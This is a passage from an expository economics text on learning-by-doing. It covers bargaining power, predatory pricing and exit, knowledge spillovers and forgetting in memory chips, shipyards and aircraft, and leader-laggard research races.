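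As buyers gain power, both sellers' markups shrink, but the larger one shrinks more. If the leader has the larger markup, its price falls further than the laggard's and it wins more sales. At a weight of 1, neither seller earns anything in any state, so neither has a prize. The laggard then has no reason to sell below cost, and their prices differ by the whole cost gap.

In the one-step market from the start of this section, the leader's chance of winning changes as follows.

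| Buyer's bargaining weight | Leader's chance of the sale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 60% |
| 1 | 82% |

Most of the change comes when buyers have nearly all the bargaining power. Until then, the laggard can still expect some profit from catching up, so it cuts its price. When buyers have all the bargaining power (a weight of 1), the leader wins more often than the 62% it would win if both sellers were myopic and set their own prices. A myopic leader would give up part of its cost advantage by charging a larger markup than the laggard, but at a weight of 1 neither seller has a markup.

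The effect can be much larger when learning is steeper. In their 2024 paper, Deng and colleagues modeled a market with three levels of know-how and calculated how long, on average, a leader at the second level stays ahead of a laggard at the first. The lead lasts 5.4 periods when sellers set prices, 11.3 periods when the buyer's weight is 0.25, and 196 periods when buyers and sellers have equal power.

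The sellers' prizes also change, which adds to the effect of the change in markups. More powerful buyers take a larger share of every future sale, which by itself makes any lead less valuable. But the leader also expects to keep its lead longer, which makes the lead more valuable. This second effect can be stronger when leads would otherwise be short. In the three-level example, the laggard has the larger prize when sellers set prices, but the leader does once the buyer's weight reaches 0.25.

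Deng and colleagues describe the three-level model as too simple to represent any industry. In the newer paper, they also solve a thirty-level model and find that a modest increase in buyers' power again raises the leader's prize relative to the laggard's, provided that forgetting is not too likely. When forgetting is common, leads already last a long time, so they have less room to lengthen, and bargaining mainly reduces what a lead is worth. Deng and colleagues also report that several of their results hold when buyers both negotiate and look ahead.

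In the three-level market, one firm can also dominate when neither increasing dominance nor increasing increasing dominance holds in every state. For bargaining weights between 0.25 and 0.445, prices violate these conditions, yet the expected Herfindahl index is close to 1 after four periods. A laggard may price aggressively in some states, but this does little to reduce concentration if the market rarely reaches those states.

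Bargaining power also affects whether a government should help the laggard. When sellers set prices in the three-level market, a first-level laggard wins sales more often than a planner would choose, so the best policy is to tax its sales. Once the buyer's weight exceeds 0.4, the laggard sells too little in every state, and the best policy is to subsidize it. Deng and colleagues also tested taxes and subsidies designed on the assumption that sellers set prices. These do more harm than good once the buyer's weight exceeds 0.06.

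## When a leader can shut its rivals out

In the cases from the previous section where leads faded, the laggard always kept some chance of making the next sale. If a leader can take that chance away, the laggard stops learning and its costs stop falling. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988), in *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies*, identified conditions under which competition between learning firms persists or ends in monopoly. Monopoly is most likely when firms learn only from their own sales, buyers see the products as close substitutes, and firms compete hard on price. A firm that gets slightly ahead can then undercut its rival until the rival sells nothing.

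### From one sale to a permanent lead

An example with the shortest possible learning curve shows how this works. A single sale lowers a firm's unit cost from 10 to 8.50. The discount factor is 0.9, and the products are identical, so each buyer takes the lower price.

Once both firms have made a sale, competition pushes the price down to 8.50 and neither makes a profit. The laggard needs only one sale to catch up, but it would gain nothing by doing so, so it won't sell for less than its own cost of 10. The leader charges just under 10, wins every sale and earns about 1.50 per period.

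The leader keeps its rival out without selling below its own cost. The losses come on the first sale, when neither firm is ahead. Winning that sale brings future profits worth 13.50 today, so both firms cut their opening price to −3.50, meaning they would pay the buyer to take the unit. The winner's loss on this sale cancels all its later profit. Over the life of the market, buyers pay 86.50 in discounted terms, which equals the cost of producing the units.

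The lead lasts only if learning is private. If the leader's sales also lowered the laggard's cost, the laggard could catch up without selling anything.

### How similar the products must be

When products differ, the laggard has some chance of making a sale. It also has a reason to want one, because two firms with different products still earn a profit if the laggard catches up. The next table keeps the same costs and discount factor but uses logit demand, in which products become closer substitutes as σ falls.

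| σ | Leader's chance of the next sale | Average periods until the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 152 |

The laggard eventually reaches the bottom of the learning curve in every row. But when the products are nearly identical, getting there may take so long that the leader has the market almost to itself for most of the product's life.

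Logit demand also assumes that a few buyers will pay any premium for the product they prefer. If there is a limit to what they will pay, the laggard has a choke price, at which its sales fall to zero. A choke price is one example of a shut-out element, a market feature that lets one firm stop the other's sales altogether.

Suppose no buyer will pay more than 0.20 extra for a preferred product, and preferences are spread evenly up to that limit in both directions. Two equal firms would each earn 0.10 per period, so catching up is worth 0.90 to the laggard today, and it will charge as little as 9.10. The leader charges 8.90 and wins every buyer. It earns 0.40 per period for as long as the market lasts, so it has no reason to let the laggard make a sale. If the limit were 0.30, the leader would find it too expensive to win every buyer. The laggard would make the sale about 19% of the time and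 catch up after about five periods on average.

Whether a leader can shut out a rival also depends on whether firms compete by setting prices or quantities. In the earlier quantity-setting example, the price was 20 minus total output. Suppose the leader's unit cost has fallen to 2 while the laggard's is still 8. If the firms set prices for identical products, the leader charges just under 8 and takes the whole market. If they set quantities, the leader makes 8 units, the laggard makes 2, and the price is 10. The laggard still sells a fifth of the output and can learn from making it.

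Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) point out in *The Economics of Predation* that the advantage-denying motive disappears when firms set quantities, because one firm's output does not directly reduce what the other sells in that period.

### Driving a rival to exit

A laggard that can leave the market may do so before it finishes learning, even if buyers' tastes would always give it some chance of a sale. This gives the leader a reason to make staying unprofitable for the laggard. Cabral and Riordan studied this incentive in their 1994 price-setting model and developed it further in a 1997 paper where firms set quantities over two periods.

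In the 1997 model, firm A is committed to the market, but firm B must pay a fixed cost to operate in the second period. Firm B discovers this cost at the end of the first period and leaves if the cost exceeds its expected profit from staying. By producing more in the first period, firm A lowers its own later costs. Those lower costs reduce firm B's expected profit and make firm B more likely to leave, which would give firm A a monopoly.

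Cabral and Riordan call an action predatory if a different action would have made the rival more likely to survive, and would have been more profitable if the rival's chance of survival did not depend on the firm's choice. An older definition by Ordover and Willig compares the firm's action with what it would have done if its rival were certain to stay. Cabral and Riordan reject that comparison because a rival may leave for reasons of its own, and a firm that takes this into account is not necessarily trying to drive it out.

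The table applies their model to the earlier quantity-setting example, in which a unit costs 8 in the first period. Firm B's fixed cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25. If predation is prohibited, firm A must choose its output as if that choice had no effect on firm B's chance of leaving.

| | Predation prohibited | Predation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's first-period output | 5.19 | 6.60 |
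| Firm B's first-period output | 4.64 | 3.51 |
| First-period price | 10.18 | 9.89 |
| Firm B's chance of leaving | 12% | 34% |

Predation nearly triples firm B's chance of leaving, even though the price stays well above the unit cost of 8. Predation can therefore occur without below-cost pricing. Below-cost pricing doesn't prove predation either, because firms may price below cost simply to learn, even in a market that neither can leave.

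Predation doesn't always harm buyers. In this example, they gain about 2.8 in the first period from the lower price and lose about 2.7, after discounting, from the greater risk of monopoly.

Cabral and Riordan prove that banning predation hurts buyers if buyers and firms care little about the future. A ban also hurts buyers if predation barely affects the rival's chance of leaving and each firm cuts its output by less than the other expands. In both cases, the ban mainly raises the first-period price. A ban helps buyers if the rival is unlikely to leave without predation and cuts its output by about as much as the predator expands. Predation then barely lowers the early price, so buyers get little in return for the greater risk of monopoly. In the example, firm B offsets 80% of firm A's expansion.

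These results conflict with the test that American courts use. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court required proof that the predator priced below an appropriate measure of cost and was likely enough to recoup its losses. The cost requirement would miss the predation in the table. Cabral and Riordan argue that recoupment may be more plausible than the Court assumed, because a newcomer would have to start at the top of the learning curve.

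They don't offer a simple replacement. A court would struggle to tell a predator from a firm that produces more because its costs are lower. A rule based on their definition could also encourage a rival to hold back its own output so that the leader's normal output looks predatory.

### Two outcomes in the same market

Besanko and colleagues extend the analysis to a market without a fixed end, in which firms set prices and can enter or leave. A firm that leaves receives a scrap value, which varies randomly from 0 to 3 in their main example, and a newcomer pays a set-up cost of 3 to 6. Costs and demand are the same as in the market where Sweeting and colleagues found three equilibria, and cost falls by 25% each time know-how doubles.

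An earlier draft, *The economics of predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2012), reports detailed numbers for two of the three equilibria. In the aggressive equilibrium, a price war usually drives the laggard out, while in the accommodative one both firms stay and the lead fades.

| | Aggressive | Accommodative |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price of both firms | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Leader's price after the first sale | 0.08 | 5.34 |
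| Laggard's price after the first sale | 3.63 | 6.29 |
| Laggard's chance of leaving if it loses the next sale | 22% | 0% |
| Expected long-run Herfindahl index | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Buyers' expected long-run gain per period | 1.99 | 5.46 |
| Buyers' total discounted gain | 104.17 | 109.07 |

Both opening prices are below the unit cost of 10, including the one that leads to a lasting duopoly. Buyers' long-run gain is 64% lower in the aggressive equilibrium, but their total discounted gain is only about 4% lower, because the first buyers pay very low prices.

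Once the laggard leaves, the leader raises its price to about 8.60. No newcomer then finds the set-up cost worth paying, even though the market is open to entry. A small early lead therefore becomes permanent, even though neither firm forgets what it has learned.

Firms' expectations determine which equilibrium occurs. If both firms expect a price war to drive the laggard out, the leader has a reason to start one and the laggard has less reason to endure it. Besanko and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could persuade firms that predation won't work, for example by publishing guidelines and pursuing prominent cases.

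Aggressive equilibria can arise under ordinary conditions. With the other values in the main example held fixed, the market has several equilibria whenever σ is below 1.10. The same is true when the average scrap value is between 0.7 and 6.5. Aggressive equilibria can occur even when each doubling of know-how lowers costs by only 1%, if the products are very close substitutes (σ of 0.1). In such a market, the possibility of exit contributes far more to the monopoly than learning does.

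The model has only two firms, which may make predation look more attractive than it would be in a larger market. With three or more firms, every surviving firm benefits when a rival leaves, but the firm that cuts its price bears the cost, so each would prefer another firm to start the price war.

### Removing the incentive to exclude

To find out how much these price cuts depend on harming the rival, Besanko and colleagues split the incentive to cut prices into the advantage-building and advantage-denying motives described earlier. They then isolate the part of each that comes from changing the rival's chance of leaving in the current period.

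At the start of the aggressive equilibrium, the firms compete to learn first, because advantage-building is worth about 45.9 to each of them and advantage-denying only about 0.9. After one sale, advantage-building is worth about 4.1 to the leader and advantage-denying about 39.4, so the leader cuts its price mainly to stop the laggard from learning.

Only 6.45 of that 39.4 comes from the laggard's chance of leaving in the current period. If the laggard makes a sale, this chance falls from 22% to zero. A monopoly is worth about 31 more to the leader than its present position, so preventing that fall is worth about 0.22 × 0.95 × 31, where 0.95 is the discount factor. The rest comes from keeping a surviving laggard weak, which includes the chance that it leaves later. A definition of predation limited to immediate exit therefore omits most of the leader's incentive to exclude its rival.

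Besanko and colleagues next calculate what would happen if a regulator could make firms ignore some of these motives when setting prices. They vary the strength of learning, the similarity of the products and the scrap value, two at a time. For markets with more than one equilibrium, the table shows the share of equilibria that each such rule eliminates, with ranges covering the three pairs of parameters. The figures come from the draft, which tests four rules, while the published paper has the first three.

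| What firms must ignore when setting prices | Share of equilibria eliminated |
|---|---|
| Both motives entirely | 84–97% |
| The advantage-denying motive | 85–97% |
| The effect of a sale on the rival's chance of immediate exit | 39–69% |
| Only the advantage-denying part of that effect | 36–75% |

The first two rules eliminate the aggressive equilibria in the main example and leave a lasting duopoly, with a long-run Herfindahl index of 0.50. The two narrower rules eliminate neither the aggressive nor the accommodative equilibrium in that example. When learning is slightly slower, with costs falling by 20% each time experience doubles, the narrower rules eliminate the two most concentrated equilibria, which have indices of 0.80 and 0.89.

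The broadest rule reduces concentration, but on average it also substantially reduces the total discounted gains of buyers and of society as a whole, because it removes the early competition that gives buyers low prices. A ban on advantage-denying alone reduces concentration about as effectively, with only a small average loss to buyers, and in most of the comparisons it raises the total gains to society. The draft concludes that rules aimed at advantage-denying come closest to helping buyers both early and late.

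Such a rule would still be hard to apply, because a regulator would need to know how each sale changes the firms' future profits. The results also vary from market to market. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* gives a single example, in which rules against predation harm buyers at least in the short run.

### When no firm can serve the whole market

In the price-setting models above, a leader can serve every buyer it wins without raising its unit cost. Fudenberg and Tirole found that learning rules out perfect competition under this assumption. But if costs eventually rise with output, as in the model by Petrakis and colleagues from the first section, perfect competition can survive even when all learning is private.

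Their result requires firms that are too small to influence the price, free entry, the same technology for every firm and a positive fixed cost. It also requires that, beyond some level of output, two firms can produce the same total more cheaply than one. Under these conditions, the model has a single set of equilibrium prices, and the outcome is the one a social planner would choose. A firm that has learned more than its rivals cannot undercut them all, because its costs would rise too far as it expanded.

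Whether learning then raises concentration depends on which costs it reduces. Petrakis and colleagues compare equally strong learning in variable and fixed costs, using an example in which buyers always spend the same total amount. For every 100 firms in the industry without learning, there are about 94 if learning lowers variable costs and 111 if it lowers fixed costs. Lower variable costs make it worthwhile for each firm to produce more, while lower fixed costs let smaller firms survive. They also cite a 1982 study by Lieberman that found no systematic relation between learning by doing and industry concentration.

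Some firms may still leave, and their departure can look like the result of predation even when it isn't. In another example, no firm can influence the price, so none can cut it to drive out the others. The price still falls from 8.94 to 6.63 between the first period and the second. About 4% of the firms, all smaller than the rest, leave after the first period, and the remaining firms go from a loss to a profit. The small firms are useful at first because inexperienced firms' costs rise steeply with output, but they are no longer needed once the larger firms have learned to produce more cheaply.

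## How much of what a firm learns stays with it

A leader can shut out its rival for good only if it keeps what it learns. In practice, rivals pick up part of a firm's know-how, and part of it decays. The size of a lead therefore depends on how steeply costs fall with experience, how much rivals learn from a firm's sales, and how fast firms lose know-how. Economists have estimated all three, most thoroughly for memory chips, wartime ships and wide-bodied aircraft.

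### What a leak does to the prize

A spillover makes a sale less valuable to the firm that wins it, because the sale also teaches the loser. Take the one-step learning curve again, with unit costs of 10 and then 8.50. Suppose that each sale also teaches the other firm with probability s. Once one firm is ahead, the two prizes are

leader's prize = (1 − s) · (value of leading − value of being level)

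laggard's prize = (1 − s) · (value of being level − value of trailing)

The laggard catches up with probability s whichever firm makes the sale, so winning the sale changes the outcome only when the laggard would not otherwise catch up. The table uses logit demand with σ equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The last column counts from when one firm takes the lead.

| Chance that a sale teaches the rival | Opening price of both firms | Leader's chance of the next sale | Average periods until the laggard catches up |
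|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.65 | 54% | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 11.11 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.42 | 62% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 11.90 | 62% | 1.1 |

Leakage makes the leader more likely to win the next sale, because a laggard that may learn from the leader's sales has less reason to cut its own price. At s = 0.3, the laggard's discounted prize is 0.57, compared with 1.21 when nothing leaks. But the lead also ends sooner, because the laggard can catch up without making a sale.

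Both firms also compete less hard for the first sale. Each expects a discounted profit of 9.43 at s = 0.3, up from 8.79 without leakage. Buyers pay slightly more in total, 106.0 instead of 105.3, because they lose more from weaker early competition than they gain from the faster fall in costs.

Buyers can benefit from leakage when lower prices increase total sales. *Learning Curve Spillovers and Market Performance* (Ghemawat and Spence, 1985) extended the theory of learning-curve competition to leakage, which Spence had already examined in his two-period model. Leakage weakens each firm's reason to produce early, but it also means that every unit produced lowers costs across the industry.

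The earlier quantity-setting example shows both effects. If a share s of each firm's learning reaches the other, firm i's second-period profit becomes

((a − b + (2 − s)γqᵢ − (1 − 2s)γqⱼ) / 3)²

When 30% of what each firm learns leaks to its rival (s = 0.3), the gain in a firm's later profit from its own early output falls slightly, from a factor of 2 to 1.7. The harm from its rival's early output falls much more, from a factor of 1 to 0.4. If more than half of learning leaks, the rival's early output raises the firm's later profit.

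With the same numbers as before, a leak of 0.3 reduces each firm's first-period output from 4.97 to 4.86 but raises its second-period output from 4.83 to 5.05. Buyers lose about 2.1 in the first period and gain about 4.0 in the second, after discounting.

### Memory chips

Most measured progress ratios fall between 0.70 and 0.95. If no knowledge leaks or decays, a firm with four times its rival's experience has a unit cost about half its rival's at a ratio of 0.70, but only 10% lower at 0.95.

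Memory chips are near the middle of this range. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output may be faulty, but with experience manufacturers can get this below 10%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) gives the best-known estimates of how much manufacturers learn from one another. It uses quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

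The firms' costs were not available, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that firms compete by choosing quantities, which implies that a firm with a larger share has a larger markup. Under their main assumption about demand, a firm with 20% of the market has a marginal cost of 89% of the price. This cost is net of the future savings from learning, like the virtual marginal cost in the earlier models.

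They then measured each firm's experience as

own output + h · (output of other firms in its country) + f · (output of foreign firms)

If h and f were both 0, all learning would be private, and if both were 1, a firm would learn as much from a rival's chip as from its own. The average estimates were 0.28 for h and 0.32 for f, so a firm learned over three times as much from a chip it made as from one made by another firm. Each doubling of this combined experience lowered cost by 20% on average, with estimates for different chips ranging from 14% to 29%.

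A leak of about 0.3 per chip can remove most of a leader's cost advantage, because a firm's rivals together make far more chips than it does. Suppose a leader has made 20 of every 100 chips and a laggard has made 5. If learning were private, the leader would have four times the laggard's experience and a 36% lower cost. With a leak of 0.3, the leader has the equivalent of 44 chips of experience (its own 20 plus 0.3 times the other 80) and the laggard has 33.5, so the leader's cost is about 8% lower.

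Although some of what a firm learns reaches its rivals, it still has a strong incentive to sell. Each extra chip adds one unit to the maker's experience and only about 0.3 to a rival's. Irwin and Klenow therefore conclude that firms capture most of the benefit of an additional chip, even though most of a typical firm's total experience comes from other firms.

National borders made little difference to how learning spread. For every chip they studied, Irwin and Klenow could reject the idea that learning spread within a country but stopped at its border. Japanese firms did not learn faster from their own output than other firms did, contrary to a common explanation at the time for their success. The data were not sufficient to determine whether Japanese firms learned an unusual amount from each other.

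Foreign rivals share the benefit of what a firm learns, which weakens the argument for subsidizing a national champion. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, say that spillovers may still justify government action to stimulate research on chip manufacturing. But their earlier estimates do not show how the knowledge spread between firms. It may have moved with engineers who changed jobs, or through joint ventures and informal exchanges in which firms gave something in return. A subsidy is harder to justify if firms already compensate each other for what they learn.

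Experience also carried over poorly from one generation of chips to the next. It made an economically meaningful difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms with no experience of the previous chip entered the market with the 64K generation, while five firms left. Since each generation lasted only three to five years, a leader had little time to profit from its know-how before much of it became obsolete.

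Knowledge can be hard to move even within a company. IBM engineers reported in 1982 that their plants in Germany and Vermont quickly shared improvements in making 64K chips, but a later study of Japanese manufacturers argued that much of the learning depended on conditions in a particular plant. Irwin and Klenow could not test these accounts because they had no plant-level data. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of the knowledge a firm gains while developing a process is specific to the place where it did the work, so the firm loses part of that knowledge when it transfers the process.

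### Ships and aircraft

A firm can lose know-how without changing its product or moving its factory. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They modeled a yard's know-how as a fixed share of the previous month's know-how plus the current month's production. Their estimates imply that the yards lost about 25% of their know-how a month. At that rate, about 3% of the original know-how would remain after a year.

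"The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings", a 1990 study of wartime shipyards, found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, which suggests that they had learned from the earlier ones. But once a yard was operating, it did not appear to benefit from what other yards learned. A newcomer may thus be able to copy an industry's basic methods but not a rival's later improvements.

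*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied the same method to the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied passenger jet. Lockheed supplied data on the direct labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft it built between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed an ordinary learning curve, with labour per aircraft falling by about 30% for each doubling of cumulative output. Aircraft number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, but labour requirements rose after that.

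Demand for aircraft was unstable in the 1970s, and Lockheed's production varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. When it cut production, it lost trained workers and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. The union contract made the loss of experience worse by letting senior workers claim vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. Filling one opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

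Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost 4% of its know-how a month, so that 61% remained after a year. Adding a single parameter for forgetting to the ordinary learning curve reduced the sum of squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. It also raised the estimated learning rate to between 35% and 40% for each doubling of surviving experience. The raw figures had understated how fast Lockheed learned, because some of its new learning replaced what it had forgotten.

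The decay limits how much know-how a firm can hold at a given rate of production. A firm that loses 4% of its know-how a month and produces at a steady rate will eventually hold experience equivalent to 25 months' output. If Lockheed had built 42 aircraft a year indefinitely, its experience would have levelled off at the equivalent of about 88 aircraft. At 4 a year, it would have settled at about 8, however many Lockheed had built before.

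A leader that keeps outselling its rival can therefore keep a cost advantage, but old sales matter less and less. Suppose one firm always builds three aircraft for every two its rival builds. Its know-how settles at one and a half times the rival's, so at Benkard's learning rates it needs 22% to 26% less labour per aircraft. If the two firms' sales become equal, the advantage fades.

Lockheed also had to relearn part of the job when it introduced a shorter version of the L-1011. Benkard estimated that about 70% of experience carried over between the two types, even though Lockheed built both in the same plants. At that rate, a new version needs 25% to 30% more labour than it would if all the experience carried over. A firm that adapts its product to win customers may therefore give up some of its cost advantage.

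Estimates in the wider literature put the loss of know-how at 4% to 25% a month. A firm would lose half its experience in 17 months at the lowest rate and in less than two and a half months at the highest. Thompson (2007) re-examined the Liberty yards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found much slower forgetting than the original study had, so the upper end of the range is doubtful.

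### Why a fitted curve can mislead

Cumulative output rises over time, and so do many other things that reduce costs. Suppose better machines from outside suppliers lower every firm's cost by 5% a year, and no firm learns anything from production. If cumulative output doubles every two years, cost falls by about 10% with each doubling. A researcher who plotted cost against output would find an apparent learning curve with a progress ratio of about 0.90.

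If firms also learn, the fitted curve combines their learning with the outside improvement. A true progress ratio of 0.90 would look like 0.81. Because the outside improvement also lowers the rival's costs, a leader with twice its rival's experience would have a cost advantage of 10%, not the 19% implied by the fitted curve.

Adding a time trend is the obvious remedy, but experience and time often move so closely together that the data can't separate their effects. When Irwin and Klenow added one, their average learning rate barely changed, from 20% to 18%, but the estimates for some individual chips changed a lot, falling from 18% to 1% for 1M chips and rising from 19% to 32% for 4M chips. The average is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one chip.

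Another problem with many older studies is that they used prices instead of costs. The first company to make a new chip has the market to itself, but competitors may enter later. Under Irwin and Klenow's main assumptions, a monopolist charges 2.25 times its marginal cost, while each of 20 equal firms charges only 3% above marginal cost. If a market went from one firm to 20, the price would fall by 54% even if nobody's costs changed.

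For years, economists and policymakers commonly assumed that chip costs fell by 28% with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a 1979 report by the US Department of Commerce, which compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975. The report did not account for anything else that might have lowered prices.

Their own method corrects for shrinking markups, but it depends on an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. Across the assumptions they tried, the average learning rate stayed close to 20%, while leakage varied from about 0.2 to 0.4. They also note that their simpler estimation method, which gave the most precise results, may understate learning and overstate leakage.

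Gains from investment can also be mistaken for gains from experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that new equipment accounted for a substantial part of the productivity gains that earlier researchers had credited to learning. In chip making, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to raise yields, not to production volume alone.

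*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* used quarterly data on DRAM firms and found smaller learning effects after accounting for the several types of chip each firm made. Learning was strongest early in a chip's life.

Lower costs can also cause higher output. A firm that finds a cheaper way to build aircraft can lower its price and sell more, so it will have both low costs and high output even if it learns nothing from the extra production. Benkard dealt with this by using changes in output linked to oil prices, world economic growth and other conditions outside Lockheed's control.

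Forgetting is especially hard to detect when production is smooth. Benkard points out that the same military aircraft data might fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. The two explanations make different predictions only when production slows or stops. Lockheed's erratic output was therefore useful for measuring forgetting.

Benkard also tested other explanations for the rise in labour hours, including a strike in 1977, building two versions at once and changes in the production rate. None fitted the whole record as well as forgetting combined with incomplete transfer of experience between versions. But the estimates come from a single aircraft programme, and they don't separate what individual workers forgot from what Lockheed lost when people left or changed jobs.

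### Which industries became concentrated

Lockheed rarely sold its L-1011 passenger jet for more than marginal cost, lost several billion dollars on the programme and stopped production in the early 1980s. By the time Benkard wrote, only two firms made large commercial aircraft.

Benkard's later model of this market, in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (2004), reproduces both the high concentration and the long periods in which firms sold below their current marginal cost. Besanko and colleagues cite this work as evidence that forgetting is essential to explaining the market's history. Learning was only one cause of the concentration, since designing a new aircraft is so expensive that few firms could have entered anyway.

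Memory chips had a steep learning curve as well, but the industry did not become a monopoly during the period that Irwin and Klenow studied. On average, 18 firms sold each generation of chip, and only four of the 32 firms sold all seven. Knowledge leaked between firms, which kept their cost differences small, and each new generation gave outsiders another chance to enter.

The DRAM industry later consolidated, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron came to make most of the world's supply. None of them had made the 4K or 16K chips, the earliest in Irwin and Klenow's data.

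## When the lead depends on research effort rather than sales

In the pricing models, only the firm that makes a sale learns from it. When firms improve through research instead, both can make progress in the same period and leave the gap between them unchanged. The leader's advantage then depends on how much progress each firm makes.

### Which firm works harder

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) describes competition between two firms by a single number, the gap between them. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and effort is costly. Chance also moves the gap, so the firm that works harder doesn't always improve its position.

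Their central result is that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' joint value. This is easiest to see if the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, because each firm's effort is then proportional to what it would gain from moving the gap one step in its favor. When steps are small, the laggard would gain about as much from narrowing the gap by one step as it would lose if the gap widened by one step. The leader's effort minus the laggard's is therefore roughly proportional to the change in joint value when the lead grows by one step. The same comparison determined which firm had the larger prize when firms set prices.

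The firms' joint value depends on what they earn from customers and what they spend on effort. Earnings often favour the leader, because two unequal firms tend to earn more in total than two evenly matched ones. Effort costs can work for or against the leader.

### An example with three states

Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, a draft he later abandoned, used a model in which a firm is ahead, level or behind. The example here puts numbers on those three states. In each period, a firm moves up one state with probability

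0.3 + its own effort − its rival's effort

and moves down with probability 0.3 plus its rival's effort minus its own. A lead cannot exceed one step, so the leader works only to avoid being caught. An effort of x costs 30x², and the discount factor is 0.9. If V is a firm's expected discounted profit in each state, the best efforts are

leader's effort = 0.015 · (V ahead − V level)

laggard's effort = 0.015 · (V level − V behind)

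each firm's effort when level = 0.015 · (V ahead − V behind)

Level firms work hardest, because the same effort helps a firm take the lead and stops its rival from taking it.

In every row of the table, level firms earn 5 each before effort costs, and a leader earns 6 more than a laggard. The rows differ only in the combined profit of the leader and the laggard.

| Leader's and laggard's profits | Total when one leads (10 when level) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Each firm's effort when level | Chance per period that the lead ends |
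|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 14 | 0.222 | 0.075 | 0.296 | 15% |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.260 | 25% |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.247 | 29% |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.236 | 32% |

In the first row, total profit is lowest when the firms are level, and the leader puts in three times as much research effort as the laggard. In the last row, total profit is highest when the firms are level, and the laggard puts in 23% more effort than the leader.

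The leader also works harder in the second row, where total profit never changes. Two level firms together spend about 4.05 per period on effort, compared with 1.05 when one firm leads. By staying ahead, the leader protects its profit and avoids the higher spending. The laggard would earn more profit by catching up, but it would then have to spend more on effort. Rasmusen explains the leader's greater effort this way. He found a flaw in his proof for games of more than two periods, but the example has no final period and the leader still works harder.

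The firms can save more in effort costs than they lose in profits. In the third row, they earn 2 less in total when one leads but save about 2.7 in effort costs, so the leader still works slightly harder.

### When the gap can keep growing

Economists have also studied research races in which the gap between leader and follower can take many sizes. According to *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), Harris and Vickers found in a 1987 model of such a race that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

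Hammond (2025) solved a related contest with no limit on the gap in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*. Two players spend money to push a randomly moving marker in opposite directions, and only the eventual winner receives a prize. The total prize is fixed, so only spending can change the players' joint value. Both players spend heavily when the marker is near one position, which Hammond calls the battlefield, and much less when it is far from there.

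In the simplest version, the push depends on the difference between the two players' spending, divided by their total spending. The push can move the marker by at most one unit per unit of time, while chance moves it by about one unit over the same time. Hammond's equations then imply that the leader spends five times as much as the laggard when the marker is one unit from the battlefield, and 11 times as much when it is two units away. At two units, the leader spends about 90% less than at the battlefield, and the laggard about 99% less.

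These results depend on the players' prizes being equal or nearly equal. If one has more to gain from winning, the other may expect to lose and stop trying. In Hammond's continuous game, any difference in prizes rules out the kind of equilibrium he studies. Versions in which the marker moves in separate steps allow a small difference.

### What can make the laggard work harder

Effort costs can favour the laggard. If both firms expect to spend heavily on effort when the gap is a certain size, their joint value at that gap is low, and the gap tends to move away from that size. The direction in which the gap tends to move also affects how hard the firms work. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that these two effects can reinforce each other. In some equilibria, the laggard works harder even though every other effect favours the leader.

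A leader may also gain less from an innovation that replaces a product it already sells. Rasmusen contrasts two models of patent races. In a 1982 model by Gilbert and Newbery, a monopolist outspends a challenger to patent a substitute for its own technology if a monopoly with both technologies would earn more than two competing firms. In a 1985 model by Reinganum, the incumbent spends less than its challengers because winning would replace revenue it already has and give it no advantage in the next race.

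### How a firm's position changes its gain from investing

Joint value is hard to work out from a market's prices and costs, because it depends on everything the firms will do later. Athey and Schmutzler instead ask how a firm's profit changes with its own position and its rivals' positions. A firm's position is its total improvement so far, for example in cost or quality. They show that, under four conditions, myopic leaders invest at least as much as myopic laggards.

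The earlier quantity-setting market, in which the price is 20 minus total output, illustrates the first three. If two firms both have unit costs of 8, either would gain 5.78 per period by cutting its cost to 7 while the other's stayed at 8.

- A firm gains more from an improvement when its own position is better. If its cost is already 6 and its rival's is 8, a further cut of 1 is worth 7.56.
- A firm gains less when its rival's position is better. If its cost is 8 and its rival's is 6, a cut of 1 is worth 4.89.
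- A firm gains less when its rival invests more. If both firms start at 8 and the rival also cuts its cost to 7, the gain falls from 5.78 to 5.33.
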